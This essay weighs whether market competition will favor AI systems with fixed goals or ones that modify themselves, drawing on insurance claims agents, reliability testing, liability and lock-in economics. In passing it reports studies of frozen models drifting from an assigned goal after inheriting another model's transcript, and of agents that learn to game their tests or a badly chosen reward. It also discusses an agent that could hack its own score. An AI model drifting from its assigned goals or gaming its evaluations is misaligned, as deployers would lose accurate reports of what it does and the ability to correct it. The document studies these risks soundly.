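# Will Market Competition Favor Fixed-Goal AI Systems over Self-Modifying Ones?

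## What counts as a fixed or a self-modifying system

Most AI systems on the market run on a model that stopped learning before it went on sale. Developers are working on systems that keep learning from their work, and some systems already rewrite their own instructions and tools. Whether competition will favor fixed or changing systems depends on buyers, costs and law as much as on technology. Some people expect buyers to pay for stability, because they can test a stable system once and rely on the result. Others expect systems that learn on the job to outperform those that don't, and buyers to choose them for their performance. A middle view is that the winners will keep their goals fixed while their knowledge grows in tested steps.

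A fixed-goal system keeps the aims its developer and deployer set, whatever else it learns. A self-modifying system changes its own weights, instructions, tools or code during use, without anyone approving each change. A system could be both or neither, so the two labels are not opposites.

### The parties, and an insurer

A developer trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer is a business or public body that uses an AI system in its operations, usually by buying access from a developer. Users are the people who interact with the system, and regulators set and enforce the rules. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also defines a "provider" as whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, which may be a software firm that never trained a model. The Act says an AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so its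 definition covers both fixed and self-modifying systems.

In Australia, for example, the insurer Allianz uses AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps by themselves) for food-spoilage claims under AUD$500. Seven agents do tasks such as checking coverage and looking for fraud, and a human makes the final payout decision, according to the trade outlet Insurance News. Allianz says in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* that a claim reaches human review in under five minutes, and that the whole process now takes a day or a few hours instead of several days. In its German pet insurance, Allianz processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically in 2025 and sent uncertain cases to human experts, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

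Suppose another insurer builds a claims agent like these on a model rented from a developer. The insurer is the deployer, and its claims handlers and customers are the users. The insurer instructs the agent in writing to pay valid claims promptly and pass doubtful ones to a person.

### How a model learns, and when it stops

The agent's responses depend on the model's weights, which are numbers inside the model. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training for particular work, using material such as old claims files. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

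After training, the model is used with its weights frozen. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that a released model typically works from its context window, the limited amount of information it can process in one session, and keeps nothing afterwards. For the claims agent, the context holds the insurer's instructions, the policy and the customer's receipts. A memory system carries information between sessions by storing notes outside the model and feeding them back in later. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) stresses that a frozen model can reason about its notes, but without them it is no more capable than before.

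Continual learning would store the experience in the model's weights. IBM's *What is continual learning?* defines it as training a model on new tasks in sequence while preserving its ability to do the old ones. This is hard because new training tends to erase earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Wilf-Townsend wrote in December 2025 that no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use.

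### What changes, who approves it, and how often

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent system as $\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$, where $\psi$ is the underlying model, $C$ its context (instructions and memory), $W$ its tools, and $\Gamma$ the way the parts fit together. A self-evolving system applies a rule $f(\Pi, \tau, r) = \Pi'$, which takes the current system, a record $\tau$ of what it did and the feedback $r$ it got, and returns a changed system.

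That list does not include goals. Gao and colleagues treat goals as part of the environment, supplied to the agent with each task. In practice, a deployer often writes the goal into the agent's standing instructions, which are part of $C$. An agent with permission to edit its own instructions can therefore also edit the statement of its goal.

Who or what approves a change is a separate question from which part of the system changes. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) object to discussing self-improvement as a single thing and split it into five parts, one of which is the filter that selects and approves edits. That filter could be a person, a fixed test or the system's own judgment. They propose a two-gate test that passes an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the system's capacity, roughly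 the variety of patterns it can fit, under a cap. They prove that without some bound of this kind on capacity, a series of edits that each looked like an improvement can make a learnable task unlearnable.

A regulator or deployer can also approve changes in advance. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, systems that keep learning after sale are exempt if the provider determined the changes beforehand and the original assessment covered them. An insurer could similarly let its agent move the fraud threshold between two agreed values.

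A system is self-modifying if it makes changes to itself, however rarely it does so. According to Wilf-Townsend, the coding-assistant company Cursor updates its Tab model several times a day, but the company makes those updates, so they don't make the model self-modifying. A claims agent that rewrote its own fraud checklist once a year would be self-modifying, even though it would change far less often.

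People other than the developer can also change a system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a retailer's system for ranking job applicants. The retailer's HR department might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring and lower the cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might swap in a newer underlying model. Even the settings change can alter the system's risks, though it involves no new code or training data.

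### Five arrangements

The table applies the three questions to the insurer's claims agent. A snapshot is a dated version of a model that a deployer can keep calling until the provider retires it. A tested update is a change that must pass checks before it reaches users.

| Arrangement | What changes in use | Who approves | How often | The claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot | Nothing | Developer and deployer, before launch | Only when the deployer moves to another snapshot | Applies the same weights and the same written rules to every claim |
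| Frozen weights with memory | Stored notes | Usually nobody, note by note | Any session | Notes that one repair firm puts the month before the day on invoices, and reads the note next time |
| System edits its own instructions and tools | Instructions, checklists, code | The system, within any limits the deployer sets | After any task | Rewrites its fraud checklist after a handler overturns a decision |
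| Developer updates the weights after tests | Weights, between versions | Developer; the deployer may test again | Each release | Gets a new version, which the insurer first runs on last year's claims |
| System updates its own weights without approval | Weights | Nobody outside the system | Potentially after every task | Shifts a little with each correction, so the evening's agent differs from the morning's |

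A deployer can be wrong about which arrangement it has. If the insurer calls the model through an alias, a name that the provider can point to a newer version, it may think it is running a frozen snapshot when it is receiving the developer's updates. A frozen component can also be part of a system that changes. CERRE describes a hospital where one vendor updates the system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Another vendor's ward alarm sets its thresholds by those scores, so the alarm may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

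Gao and colleagues count agents that improve only through memory as self-evolving. The definition of a self-modifying system used here excludes them, mainly because people can read and delete an agent's notes. *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that learning held in weights is hard to inspect, attribute or delete. If the claims agent has wrongly noted that claims from a certain postcode are often fraudulent, the insurer can find the note and remove it, but the same lesson would be much harder to find if it were spread across billions of weights. Even so, memory can make agents less safe. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), agents with memory gave more unsafe responses than agents without it when both worked through the same stream of emails.

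Self-directed weight updates remain mostly a research matter. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights its graded answers to practice math problems and a programming session in which it could edit its own weights. They blocked all ordinary training methods. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. An automatic check ran on each finished edit, but the model decided whether to submit it, and in five of the first eight sessions it withdrew. Smaller models in the same family did badly. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each session was dedicated to practice problems and started from the original weights, so the experiment did not test an agent that learns as it serves customers.

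### Frozen weights do not guarantee fixed goals

Frozen weights don't guarantee a fixed goal, because what a model does also depends on its context, which changes all the time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen models for goal drift, a change in what a system in effect aims at. The models managed a simulated stock portfolio with a written goal of maximizing profit, while news and messages pushed them toward cutting emissions instead. The drift score runs from 0, when all the money is in stocks that fit the goal, to 1, when all of it is in the others. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at about zero.

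Then Menon and colleagues had each model take over a portfolio that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from the assigned goal, with the transcript of its decisions in the context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had stuck to the goal earlier, continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but still struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across all the stock-trading variants. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the set-up is close to ordinary business practice. An insurer that upgrades its claims agent, for example, will give the new agent half-finished files that include the old one's reasoning.

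Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured whether models change their stated views as text builds up. GPT-5 showed a 54.7% shift after ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, and Grok 4 showed a 27.2% shift after reading long political texts. This is weaker evidence about goals, since a good reasoner should often change its answer after hearing an argument. But the results show that testing a model in a fresh session can miss how the same weights behave after a long one.

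### A learning system can keep its goals

A system can learn without changing its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two things an agent might rewrite: its policy, the rule it uses to pick actions, and its utility function, which represents its goal by scoring outcomes. Ordinary learning rewrites neither. As an agent gains experience, it can improve while following the same rule for turning everything it has seen so far into an action.

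What if the agent can rewrite itself at will? Everitt and colleagues show that the answer turns on how it values its options. Suppose it values an action $a$, after a history $h$, as

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\pi'}(h')\,\right]$$

where $h'$ is the history once the world has responded, $\gamma$ discounts later outcomes, $V$ is the value of everything that follows, and $\pi'$ is the policy that the action leaves in place. The agent thus foresees how its edited self will behave, and it judges that behavior by $u_t$, the goals it has now. An agent that starts out optimal by this measure, they prove, will make only edits that leave its conduct just as good by its original goals. Their example is a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can set its own score to the maximum for good. By the new score the trick is perfect. By the present one it would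 lose games, so the agent leaves the bug alone.

The proof shows that an agent can keep its goals, but it gives little indication of how likely this is in a product. Language models have no explicit utility function, and *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that some standard reinforcement-learning methods already break the theorem's conditions. The theorem also assumes perfect optimization. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) drops that assumption and concludes that alignment can then deteriorate exponentially as the agent modifies itself. An agent that protects its goals will also protect badly written ones, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A deployer can more simply hold the goals fixed from outside, by putting the instructions where the agent can't change them and testing its behavior against them after each update.

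### What "favor" could mean

Competition might favor one kind of system in its share of spending, its share of use, or the survival of the firms that sell or deploy it, and a system can lead on one of these measures but not another. For example, the insurer might spend more on a frozen snapshot that decides a few thousand large claims than on a cheap assistant with memory that answers millions of routine customer questions, even though it uses the assistant far more often.

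Survival takes longer to show, and it depends on who pays when something goes wrong. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that trains a model not to discriminate, a software company that adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. Wilf-Townsend leaves open which of the three should be liable. A self-modifying product could win customers for years and then put the developer out of business if the developer bears the loss, but if the insurance agent bears it, the developer could go on selling the product while its customers fail.

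## The case that buyers will choose stable systems

*Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), by the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, argues that competition favors organizations that are reliable and accountable, and so favors those that stay much the same. Customers, investors and employees can't be sure what they will get from an organization, so they may prefer one that dependably delivers a decent result to one that does better on average but varies more. They also want it to document what it did and reconstruct how it reached its decisions. An organization can do both only if it works much the same way from one day to the next. It achieves this by writing down its goals and turning its work into routines, and what makes those routines easy to repeat also makes them hard to change.

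Kelly and Amburgey (1991), summarizing the theory, mention a care provider's ability to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment. Hannan and Freeman add that reorganizing is itself dangerous, because a firm that discards its routines is temporarily almost as fragile as a new one. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) later proved formally that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population of organizations. They also proved that this selection is stronger where organizations are intricate and where people can't easily see how the parts fit together. These theorems follow from the theory's assumptions, so they are not evidence about real firms.

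### How far the theory carries over

Some of this theory about organizations does not transfer to AI products. A deployer that regrets an update can return to the old snapshot if the developer still offers it, whereas a firm can't restore the staff and habits it had before a reorganization. Change should therefore be less dangerous for software. The theory is also about which firms survive, but a single developer can sell both a frozen model and a learning one. Finally, Hannan and Freeman measure inertia relative to how fast the environment changes, so a stable organization can still fail if its market changes faster than it does.

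The theory's argument about customers applies better to AI. An insurer buying a claims agent wants steady results and wants to be able to explain a rejected claim, much like the clients in the theory. The insurer also develops its own routines around the agent, as claims handlers learn which cases it gets wrong and managers write procedures for them. If the agent changes, those procedures may guard against mistakes it no longer makes and miss the new ones. Language models are also intricate and opaque, the two conditions under which Hannan and colleagues expect the strongest selection for inertia. Their theorem doesn't cover products, but the reasoning behind it seems to apply. The less people understand about how a system's parts interact, the worse they will be at predicting what a change will do.

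### How many tests a buyer needs

A buyer who wants reliability has to measure it somehow, and a system that stays the same is much easier to measure. Suppose the claims agent has some unknown chance $p$ of making a serious mistake on any one claim. The insurer tries it on $n$ old claims and finds no mistakes. If the claims are independent of each other, the chance of such a clean run is

$$(1-p)^n$$

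The insurer can rule out any value of $p$ so high that a clean run would have been very unlikely, say less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$. So

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a complication. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can't rule out a complication rate of just under 5%.

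To show that the agent errs on fewer than 1 claim in 10,000, the insurer needs about 30,000 clean tests. If one test fails, the insurer needs about 47,000 in all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. Ruling out a harm that occurs 1% of the time takes 299 clean prompts, and the widely used AdvBench suite has 520. For rare and catastrophic harms, Kaur finds current suites several orders of magnitude too small. For the most critical software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take roughly three billion clean runs, unless a mathematical proof covers most of the possible inputs. Such a proof requires an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for identifying suspicious insurance claims.

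The rule also holds only if the tests resemble the real work and are independent of one another. The insurer would learn little about how a system handles claims for spoiled food by testing it on 30,000 claims from a single storm. Those claims would also be so similar that they would count as far fewer than 30,000 independent tests.

### Why the evidence belongs to one version

The formula assumes a single failure rate, $p$. If the system changes, the new version has its own failure rate, which the old tests did not measure. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 claims a day and rewrites its fraud checklist every night. A day without a mistake shows that the day's version errs on fewer than about 3 claims in 1,000, but a different version handles the next day's claims. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 claims without a mistake, and no version handles that many. Thirty days without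 a mistake show that the thirty versions averaged less than 1 mistake in 10,000 claims, but they set no limit on the failure rate of the thirty-first, which the insurer will use next.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of letting a deployed model learn, ahead of the computing time, is that it changes the file that was tested. A model that has been in service for a while has a benchmark report, a security review, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. The researchers devised a way to add knowledge to a compressed model so that the operator can always recover the original file bit for bit, but they don't claim that the original's test results hold for the updated model.

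*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked at five updates within model families and found that an update can raise average accuracy and still break answers that used to be right. No single warning sign, such as the new model's confidence, predicted across all the tasks which answers would break. Even if most changes are small and the old results stay roughly right on average, as a defender of learning systems could argue, an insurer can't save effort by retesting only the claims that look risky. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses in models that judge search results, although the losses shrank as a model matured and its updates became refinements rather than overhauls.

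How much of the old evidence survives a change? Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked this out for safety-critical software such as the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Say the old version is known to fail at a rate $p_A$, and an assessor is confident to degree $c$ that the new one is no worse. Before any new tests, the expected failure rate of the new version could be as high as

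$$c\,p_A + (1-c)$$

If $p_A$ is 1 in 10,000 and confidence in the update is 99%, the bound is about 1 in 100, so a 1% doubt makes the guarantee a hundred times weaker. The bound is deliberately harsh because it assumes that a worse version would fail every time, which even one clean test would rule out. But it shows how much a claim of very high reliability depends on being nearly certain about the update.

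In less extreme cases, some of the evidence carries over. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, complain that assessors tend to keep all the old evidence or throw all of it away. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count as about 120 summer ones. The car stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work, so it is unknown how much evidence would carry over to a changed AI model.

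If the insurer has 30,000 old claims with known correct answers, it can also rerun the tests by computer on each new version. This works well for a developer's update every few months, which weakens the case for never changing anything, but it helps much less with an agent that changes after every claim. A system that chooses its own edits by their test scores may also learn to suit the test, which is why *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for evaluations separate from the scores that selected the change, and for checks on memory, tools and workflows along with the weights. A buyer persuaded by the statistical argument should want all of those held fixed too, and many products with frozen weights would not qualify.

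### Contracts and blame

A vendor can warrant a frozen system by attaching a test report and promising to pay if the delivered system doesn't match it. To warrant a system that rewrites itself, the vendor would have to promise how it will behave after months of work on customer data that the vendor doesn't control and may never see. The vendor could instead promise limits on what the system may edit, a log of every change and a way to undo them. Those are useful, but they wouldn't compensate an insurer whose system had wrongly rejected a thousand claims.

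Deployers have reason to care whether a system is stable, because an injured customer will usually go after the deployer first. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for the information on its website and ordered it to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. To recover such a loss from the vendor, a deployer would generally have to show that the fault lay in what the vendor sold. If the system is frozen, the deployer can rerun the disputed case, several times if the answers vary, to see whether the mistake recurs. But the version of a self-modifying system that made the decision may no longer exist. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists losing track of which version was in use among the ways that updates make agents less safe.

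Saving a copy at every change would fix that, though it would take some storage. But the copies would not settle who caused the fault. The vendor could argue that the customer's data taught the agent its bad habit, and the customer could reply that a sound product would not have learned it. Wilf-Townsend's example of an insurance agent that learns to discriminate while in use raises the same difficulty. A buyer who foresees such a dispute might well pay extra to avoid it.

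A dated snapshot of a model may still change after its release. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a dated snapshot of GPT-4o as an evaluator. Eight runs in May 2026 showed a strong effect, but eight identical runs in June showed none. The researchers concluded that the provider had silently updated the model, though a change in the software that serves it might have caused the difference. This is only one case, but it means a buyer who wants stability needs the provider to guarantee it in the contract.

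In theory, insurance also favors stable systems. Insurers can cover mistakes if they can estimate how often they happen. Munich Re covers some losses from errors by AI screening tools, and its Michael von Gablenz accepts that even the best model "will always have a probability of making mistakes", as quoted in Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. An insurer can base a premium on a frozen system's failure rate, but a self-modifying system's rate changes after the premium is set. So far, though, insurers' worries are about AI in general. In *End silent AI*, the law firm Fenwick lists opacity, losses that are hard to model and the potential for large-scale harm, all of which also apply to frozen models.

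### One bad change, every customer

Suppose 1,000 businesses use the same AI system, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. If the failures are independent, about ten businesses have one in a typical year, and insurers can plan for that. Now suppose the only danger is a bad update that goes to every business, and the chance of one is 1% a year. The average loss is the same, but about once a century all 1,000 businesses have a serious failure in the same year, and in other years none do.

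Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, says in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not an upstream failure that causes a thousand losses at once. The Marketing AI Institute reports that Chubb has agreed to cover some AI risks but excludes "widespread" incidents in which one model's failure affects many clients.

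Freezing a model doesn't remove this danger, since every customer of a snapshot shares its flaws. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) describes work by Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that traces the risk to the small number of model providers, which is a problem however often the models change. A snapshot does let customers choose when to switch versions. If they switch on different dates, the first to switch will find some of the new version's faults before the rest are exposed.

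A system that learned separately at each customer would avoid the shared update, so one insurer's agent might learn to make a mistake without the others doing so. But then the customers couldn't pool their experience either. A hundred insurers that each put 300 claims through an identical system have 30,000 tests between them, provided their claims and instructions are similar enough. If their agents have come to behave differently, each insurer has its own 300 tests, enough to show only that its agent errs on fewer than 1 claim in 100. This may be the best argument that competition rewards stability, because the more customers a fixed system has, the more any new buyer can know about it.

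### Doesn't online software change all the time?

One objection is that online software would never have displaced boxed software if buyers demanded stability. Businesses already rely on software that changes every week, often without notice, and few cancel their subscriptions over it.

Most software updates are easy to live with. When one breaks a web page, users notice within minutes and the company reverses it. But if an agent became slightly too suspicious of honest customers, the problem could go unnoticed for months. Engineers can also read a change to ordinary code and test the parts it touches, whereas a change to a model's weights can alter its behavior anywhere. Where failures are expensive, many businesses pay for stability, for example through long-term support versions that get fixes but few new features. They worry about failures like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update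 from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

Still, the objection seriously weakens the idea that buyers want nothing to change. They accept constant change when the vendor tests it, can reverse it and takes the blame if it goes wrong. They also need some changes, because software that is never updated keeps its security holes. But their acceptance of online software does not show that they will accept changes that nobody at the vendor has approved.

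### Don't firms hire people who learn and change?

Employees are harder to explain away as a counterexample to the argument that buyers will choose stable systems. An insurer hires a new claims adjuster on far less evidence than 30,000 tests would provide, expects them to change a great deal in the first year, and pays them more as they do. Businesses routinely hire this way, though it is reckless by the standard of the rule of three.

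Businesses already manage employees whose judgment they can't fully predict. A new adjuster starts with small claims, has a supervisor who checks the work, and gets authority over larger sums after a good record. People can also explain their decisions, if not always accurately, and they have jobs and reputations to lose. Hannan and Freeman would add that organizations rely on routines so that results depend less on who does the work. A deployer could treat a learning agent similarly, with low limits at first and a person reviewing a sample of its decisions. That might be enough assurance for an insurer handling food-spoilage claims of a few hundred dollars.

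The comparison with a human adjuster fails because an agent can spread a mistake faster and to more claims. An adjuster who picks up a bad habit applies it only to their own claims, and a supervisor has weeks to notice, whereas an agent that learns the same habit could apply it to every claim that arrives that afternoon.

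## The case that systems which learn in use will win

An agent that learns in use can spread a good habit to every claim in an afternoon, as fast as it can spread a bad one. People who expect learning systems to win think buyers will care more about the good habits. A frozen agent is no better after a year of work than on its first day, even if its users have found its mistakes. A rival that learns from their corrections could start out equally good and be well ahead by the end of the year, and a customer who left it would have to teach the replacement from scratch.

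### Learning on the job

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work less because of their raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and get a little better with practice. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. A human editor might start at the same level but would improve with feedback. Because the models didn't improve, Patel kept paying a person to do the transcripts.

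Patel compares a business that keeps rewriting a frozen model's instructions to a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying to play. The notes get better, but no student learns the saxophone.

Models adapt within a session. When Patel replaced a model's bad paragraphs with better ones, its later suggestions improved, but it lost what it had learned about the style when the session ended. Carrying a summary into the next session helps only if the summary includes what the model needs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked out, because the summary left out the reason for the change.

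Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that developers could not profitably train in all the missing skills before release. He describes a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building one training program for this lab's macrophages and another for its next small task would never be worth the money. Patel thinks most jobs are full of such tasks. The insurer's claims handlers, for example, might know which local repair firms pad their invoices, and no developer could have taught a model that in advance.

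In a mid-2025 reply to the first essay, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought that other problems usually held AI back. He argued that models failed at long programming tasks because they got confused, and that a little extra training would probably enable them to do Patel's podcast tasks. As models get better at general work, more of their remaining mistakes should come from not knowing enough about a particular firm, which would strengthen Patel's case.

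### What a thousand copies could learn

Human experience is hard to pass on, but copies of a model could pool what each one learns. Suppose 100 insurance adjusters each handle 1,000 claims a year, and one type of fraud appears once in every 20,000 claims. Each adjuster would see it about once in 20 years. A hundred copies of an agent doing the same work and sharing their experience would see it about five times a year, and all of them could recognize it after the first case. Patel believes that an AI that learned this way across the whole economy would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become superintelligent without further advances in algorithms.

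By December 2025 Patel had qualified this, arguing that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases, so even the billionth copy doing AI research would come across something important. Both could be right about different jobs, since food-spoilage claims probably start to repeat sooner than research problems do.

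Some customers may also object to pooling. An insurer that has learned to spot a new fraud may not want its vendor to share the method with competitors. A shared model would spread bad lessons to every customer, too.

### Learning from results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue more broadly that agents will have to learn from the results of their own actions. They expect human writing to matter less as a source of new abilities because it doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. The Decoder connects the essay to Sutton's earlier argument that AI has made its biggest advances when machines with massive computing power and little built-in knowledge learned to improve themselves.

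They expect such an agent to learn from one continuous stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep for months and keep refining its advice. They also expect the agent's rewards to depend on real-world outcomes instead of people's opinions of its answers. If handlers grade the claims agent, it learns to make decisions that look right to them, but if its grade depends on which claims later prove fraudulent, it could learn to notice signs that no handler knows about.

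This would give a learning system an advantage that a frozen one could not match by copying experts. But the essay is about what AI will be able to do, and it leaves open whether businesses will want to buy it. An insurer may also have to wait months for the results of a claim, and it has to choose the right results to reward. An agent rewarded for keeping payouts low would learn to reject honest customers' claims.

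### A fixed model in a changing world

*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes a released model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training. It uses the term "time-shift forgetting" for when accuracy falls, even though the task and the weights stay the same, because the world no longer matches the training data.

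Suppose that each month another 1% of the insurer's claims start to involve something new to the agent, such as a different kind of freezer or a revised policy, and the agent gets a third of those claims wrong. After a year, about 12% of claims are unfamiliar, and 4% of all decisions are wrong for this reason alone. The insurer's 30,000 clean tests are still good evidence about last year's claims but weak evidence about this year's. Freezing an agent therefore preserves the evidence of its reliability only if its work stays the same too. The problem is especially bad with fraud, because once fraudsters find an invoice that a fixed agent accepts, they can keep sending it.

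Sutton believes this problem is permanent. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximation. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

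According to Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces* (2026), when a deployed agent makes a mistake, someone edits its instructions, but the same kind of mistake eventually comes back. The newsletter counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on turning such corrections into lasting improvements. These startups also hope to save money. If a claims agent reads 50,000 words of guidance and past cases with each of 1,000 daily claims, it processes 50 million words a day, nearly all of them repeated from one claim to the next. Providers can store and reuse some of that processing, but a smaller model trained on the material might do the job for less.

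Much of this doesn't require a system that modifies itself. The insurer can add a revised policy to the agent's instructions on the day it takes effect, and the developer can release a new model. Changing conditions are a strong argument for updating a system, but they favor self-modification only where the changes come too fast, or are too local, for a person to write down and approve each one. Bell and colleagues themselves expect more from combining and recombining many models than from continually retraining a single one.

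### Lock-in through learning

A system that learns could also keep its customers because leaving it would be expensive. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a related kind of lock-in using a two-period economic model. In the first period, the incumbent developer is the only supplier. It sets a fee $w_1$ per unit of use and a level of openness $\eta_1$, which measures how much it publishes to help customers adapt its AI model. A deployer then chooses how much effort $Q_1$ to put into adapting the AI model. More effort improves the application, which attracts more use, so $Q_1$ also stands for the amount of use. In the second period, a rival developer offers another AI model, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

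The deployer earns $\theta$ per unit of use, and its adaptation costs rise with the square of its effort, scaled by a constant $c$. Its profit in the first period is

$$(\theta - w_1)Q_1 - \frac{cQ_1^2}{1+\eta_1}$$

which is highest when

$$Q_1 = \frac{(1+\eta_1)(\theta - w_1)}{2c}$$

A lower fee or more openness therefore leads to more use. In the second period, the cost of adapting each model is

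$$\text{stay: } \frac{cQ_2^2}{(1+kQ_1)(1+\eta_2)} \qquad\qquad \text{switch: } \frac{cQ_2^2}{(1+\eta_1)(1+\tilde\eta_2)}$$

where $\eta_2$ and $\tilde\eta_2$ are the openness of the incumbent and the rival. The number $k$ measures how much each unit of early use teaches the deployer about the incumbent's model. That knowledge makes staying cheaper. But whatever the incumbent published in the first period makes switching cheaper, because the deployer can reuse some of the same tools with the rival's model. In the cases Xu and colleagues study, both developers end up charging the same low fee and being equally open in the second period, so the deployer stays if

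$$kQ_1 \ge \eta_1$$

It stays if what it has learned about this one model is worth at least as much as what it can take elsewhere.

One of their illustrations sets $\theta = 10$, $c = 0.5$ and $k = 0.03$, with a high fee of 2, a low fee of 0.8 and a maximum openness of 0.55. If the incumbent charges the high fee and is fully open, it sells 12.4 units of use. The deployer's learning is worth 0.37, less than the openness of 0.55, so the deployer leaves and the incumbent earns about 25. If the incumbent limits its openness to 0.32, it sells only 10.5 units in the first period, but the deployer stays and the incumbent earns about 36 over the two periods. When learning is strong enough, the incumbent can earn even more by charging the low fee at first, so that customers use the model and learn about it, and making the money back later.

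The theory supports learning systems only indirectly, because in it the deployer's know-how improves while the underlying model's ability stays the same. An insurer could become locked in to a frozen model this way. A self-modifying model might even weaken the lock-in, since knowing how it behaved last year is less useful once its behavior changes. For the theory to favor learning systems directly, the agent itself must store the experience, in a form that a rival can't use. Lessons in a vendor's weights would meet this condition, but notes in plain text might not, because the insurer could give them to another model. Xu and colleagues find that an incumbent has more trouble keeping a customer whose experience is portable.

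They also assume that the competing models are about equally capable, that the rival's fee is fixed, and that the deployer considers only its profit in the current period. A much better rival could outweigh the benefit of a year of learning. An insurer that foresaw the lock-in could also insist on the right to take its data and notes when it switches. Some firms already use concern about lock-in as a selling point. Xu and colleagues report that in July 2026 a coalition of developers, cloud firms and open-source groups argued that models with downloadable weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build.

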